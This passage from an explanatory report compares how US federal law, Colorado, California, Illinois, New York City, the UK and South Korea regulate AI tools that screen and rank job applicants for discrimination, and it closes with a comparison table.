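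Other plaintiffs are bringing different kinds of claims. *Harper v. Sirius XM* is a proposed class action under Title VII over alleged racial bias in one employer's AI screening. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which applicants rely partly on a federal law about consumer reports and allege that the company compiled secret profiles of them. A consumer-report claim doesn't require proof of bias, which helps applicants who cannot see how a system works. Litigation is still rare, and according to Claims Journal, many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI.

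### The federal turn since 2025

In 2023 the EEOC published guidance on how employers should check software for disparate impact, including tools they buy from vendors. It removed the guidance in January 2025, shortly after President Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the order covers the EEOC and the Justice Department. In September 2025 the EEOC reportedly told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

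The administration argues that disparate impact treats almost any difference in outcomes as discrimination, even where nobody intended it. It says this pressures employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, which it considers unfair and unconstitutional. Critics reply that employers can defend any practice the job requires, and that Congress put the rule into law. The administration is right that the rule can lead employers to act on race, as New Haven did in *Ricci*. However, its approach has a particularly large effect on cases about AI, because a language model has no motive to discover and its vendor may have none either, whereas a human manager may leave emails that reveal one.

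Trump's order changes what agencies do but not Title VII, so applicants like Mobley can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases, or none, on this theory and more from states and private plaintiffs. Federal agencies can still pursue disparate treatment, such as an employer telling a model to favour women.

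President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns a different kind of bias. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Trump cited systems that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that distorts models' output. Critics consider "neutral" too vague and fear that developers will abandon work on fairness to protect their government contracts.

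The experiments give some support to both sides. Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but a developer that stopped correcting its models could leave the older associations in place. Giving the same CV the same score under every name would avoid both problems. The order neither requires this nor regulates private employers.

In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws his administration considers too burdensome. The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies, especially small ones. It also claims that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Opponents object that a president cannot cancel state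 laws, and that Congress had just declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

The point about false results has some merit if a law requires equal selection rates for groups whose qualifications differ, but it doesn't apply to a case like Mr Diallo's, where only the name on the CV changes.

### What triggers the state and city rules

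Suppose the logistics company also hires accountants in Denver, Los Angeles, Chicago and New York. In each city, a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them.

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to assess their systems' impact. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect.

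Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies when automated technology "materially influences" important decisions, such as those about jobs, homes or loans. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) summarises the law in detail. Ranking, scoring and recommending can count if they have more than a trivial effect on the decision. Companies that use the technology must tell people beforehand. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the decision and the technology's role within 30 days, correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. Developers must tell their customers about intended uses, known limitations and the types of training data. The report lists no duty to test for bias.

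Most of the duties in Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, concern what people learn about a decision and how they can challenge it, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only partly right to describe the law as shifting the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The state's ordinary discrimination law still covers whether groups fare equally. In discrimination cases, SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the customer using the technology according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the customer used it as intended.

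SB 26-189 would probably apply to the recruiter in Denver, because the ranking determines which CVs anyone reads. This is not certain, since the law excludes certain natural-language tools. The chatbot company could also argue that it never intended its product to rank applicants. Individuals cannot sue under the law itself. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to correct a breach.

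Colorado's draft rules are still in dispute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, wants stronger rules. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, enforcement was on hold in October because Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the 2024 law in court. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the compliance deadline as 1 January 2027, so companies would be unwise to count on a delay.

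California instead explained how its existing discrimination law applies to software. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. They also require employers to keep records for four years and treat vendors that perform an employer's traditional functions as agents, much as Lin did in *Mobley*.

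The regulations clearly cover the recruiter in Los Angeles. They do not require the company to test the chatbot, but a court may consider whether it did, how good and how recent the test was, and how the company responded. A company that wants credit for its tests may therefore have to reveal results that privilege would otherwise protect. California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan points out that many systems may fall outside these rules, which apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

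The simplest trigger is in Illinois, where an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, promotion and other employment decisions. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people that they use AI for these purposes. The definition of AI includes generative AI, so the recruiter in Chicago is covered regardless of the chatbot's terms of service. The amendment does not require testing, and its duties fall on the employer. AI Law Tracker's page, updated in July, listed it as in effect from 1 January 2026.

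New York City is the only one of the four places to require a bias audit. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Within the year before an employer uses such a tool, an independent auditor must compare selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not ban a tool because of its audit results, and the audit does not cover age or disability.

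City officials interpret "substantially assist" narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A ranking that excludes 160 of 200 CVs before anyone reads them should qualify. The recruiter in New York could then use the chatbot lawfully only after an independent audit, which the makers of general chatbots have little reason to provide. But if the recruiter read every CV and treated the rank as one factor among several, the law might not apply.

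The law is easy to avoid because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and need not explain why it isn't. Few employers seem to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Because employers have this discretion, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

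Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool ranked them. New York's experience suggests that a duty to test achieves little if employers can decide privately that it doesn't apply to them.

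### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply data protection and equality law to recruitment tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audited several developers and providers of these tools with their consent. *AI tools in recruitment: audit outcomes report*, published in November 2024, found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender or ethnicity from names and other details in an application, often without the candidates' knowledge.

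Some companies made these inferences to check their own tools for bias. The ICO found the inferences too inaccurate for this purpose, which is consistent with the results of Pipal and colleagues, and warned that inferred ethnicity is sensitive data. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. This approach let the ICO examine products before any applicant had to sue, but the companies had volunteered, so it may have missed the most careless ones.

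Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination without requiring a motive. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test for promotion, and Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, for reasons nobody knew. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. They had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage themselves. The employer could still try to justify the test. An applicant could use the same argument against a chatbot's ranking without looking inside the model.

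The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Companies may now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, but they must tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, so it could matter a great deal whether a model's unstated inference about someone's ethnicity counts as such data. The rules cover employers whether they use a specialised ranking tool or a general chatbot.

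### South Korea

South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes systems as "high-impact AI" if they may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. One listed area is evaluation that seriously affects someone's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening. Businesses have to check in advance whether their system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

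For high-impact systems, businesses must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documents and explain results as far as technically possible. They must try to assess the impact on basic rights, but the act doesn't prescribe a bias test. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea's act mainly binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An employer that only uses a bought tool for its own hiring appears to be a "user" with few duties. In judging whether a system is high-impact, the ministry also reportedly considers whether a person makes the final decision. If so, a CV ranker that recruiters can overrule might not count as high-impact in South Korea, whereas the European Commission would class it as high-risk. A general chatbot's provider must tell users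 that the product uses generative AI, but the chatbot probably would not become high-impact just because a recruiter chose to rank CVs with it.

### The rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rules | Trigger | Who is responsible | Is intent needed? | Is a bias test required? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Title VII | An employment decision | Employer, and a vendor that acts as its agent | Only for disparate treatment | No | In force, but federal agencies have orders not to pursue disparate impact |
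| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Automated output that materially influences an important decision | User and developer | No | Apparently not | Due on 1 January 2027; enforcement reportedly on hold in October |
| California: employment regulations | Software that makes or assists an employment decision | Employer and its agents | Only for disparate treatment | No, but testing counts as evidence | In force since October 2025 |
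| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment | An employer's use of AI in employment decisions | Employer | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | A score or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement | Employer or employment agency | No | Yes, every year | In force since 2023, with weak enforcement |
| UK: data protection and equality law | Use of applicants' data, or unequal treatment | Employer, and often the tool's provider | No | No fixed test, but often an impact assessment | In force; looser rules on automated decisions since February 2026 |
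| South Korea: AI Basic Act | AI for evaluations in listed areas such as hiring | Companies that develop or offer AI | No | No, but businesses should try to assess the impact on rights | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
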